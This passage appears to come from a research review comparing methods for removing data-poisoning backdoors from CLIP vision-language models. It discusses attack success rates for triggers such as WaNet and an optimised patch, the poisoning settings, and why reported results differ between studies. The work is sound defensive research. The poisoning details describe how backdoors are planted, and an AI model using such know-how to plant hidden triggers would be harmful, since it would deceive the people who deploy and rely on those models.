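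PAR also did poorly when Sun and colleagues tested it. They report a 76.37% attack success rate for the optimised patch on the ViT-B/32, while the PAR paper reports 18.2%. They write that PAR's original schedule did not reproduce its published performance on their larger cleaning set, so they lowered the peak learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.000005. In the same test, the attack success rate after CleanerCLIP was 64.60%. Three fine-tuning methods with similarly low learning rates all failed on this model, which suggests that the settings or the particular backdoor mattered more than the losses.

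Two studies aren't necessarily comparable even when their settings match. Xun and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both poisoned 0.3% of a ResNet-50's training data, then cleaned the model with ten passes over 500,000 CC3M pairs, using the same batch size and peak learning rate. After cleaning with CleanCLIP, the WaNet attack succeeded 0.53% of the time in the first study and 24.98% in the second.

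Some of the differences are in the poisoning. Sun and colleagues planted their backdoors over ten passes instead of five, and used 131 real captions about mushrooms instead of a template. Xun and colleagues also appear to have cleaned with unpoisoned versions of the same 500,000 pairs they had used for the attack. If so, their cleaning data included the original version of every poisoned image with its correct caption, which a real defender is unlikely to have.

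Every other study of WaNet on OpenAI's models found a result below 1% for CleanCLIP, so the 24.98% is an outlier. InverTune's lead on that trigger is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with CleanCLIP at its best.

Results within one table are safer to compare, especially when the researchers have no stake in which method ranks higher. Sun and colleagues had no reason to favour CleanerCLIP or PAR over CleanCLIP. On the ResNet-50, CleanerCLIP left less of the backdoor than CleanCLIP did for all six triggers, and PAR left less for five of them. For the optimised patch, the stronger removal came with clean accuracy two to three points lower.
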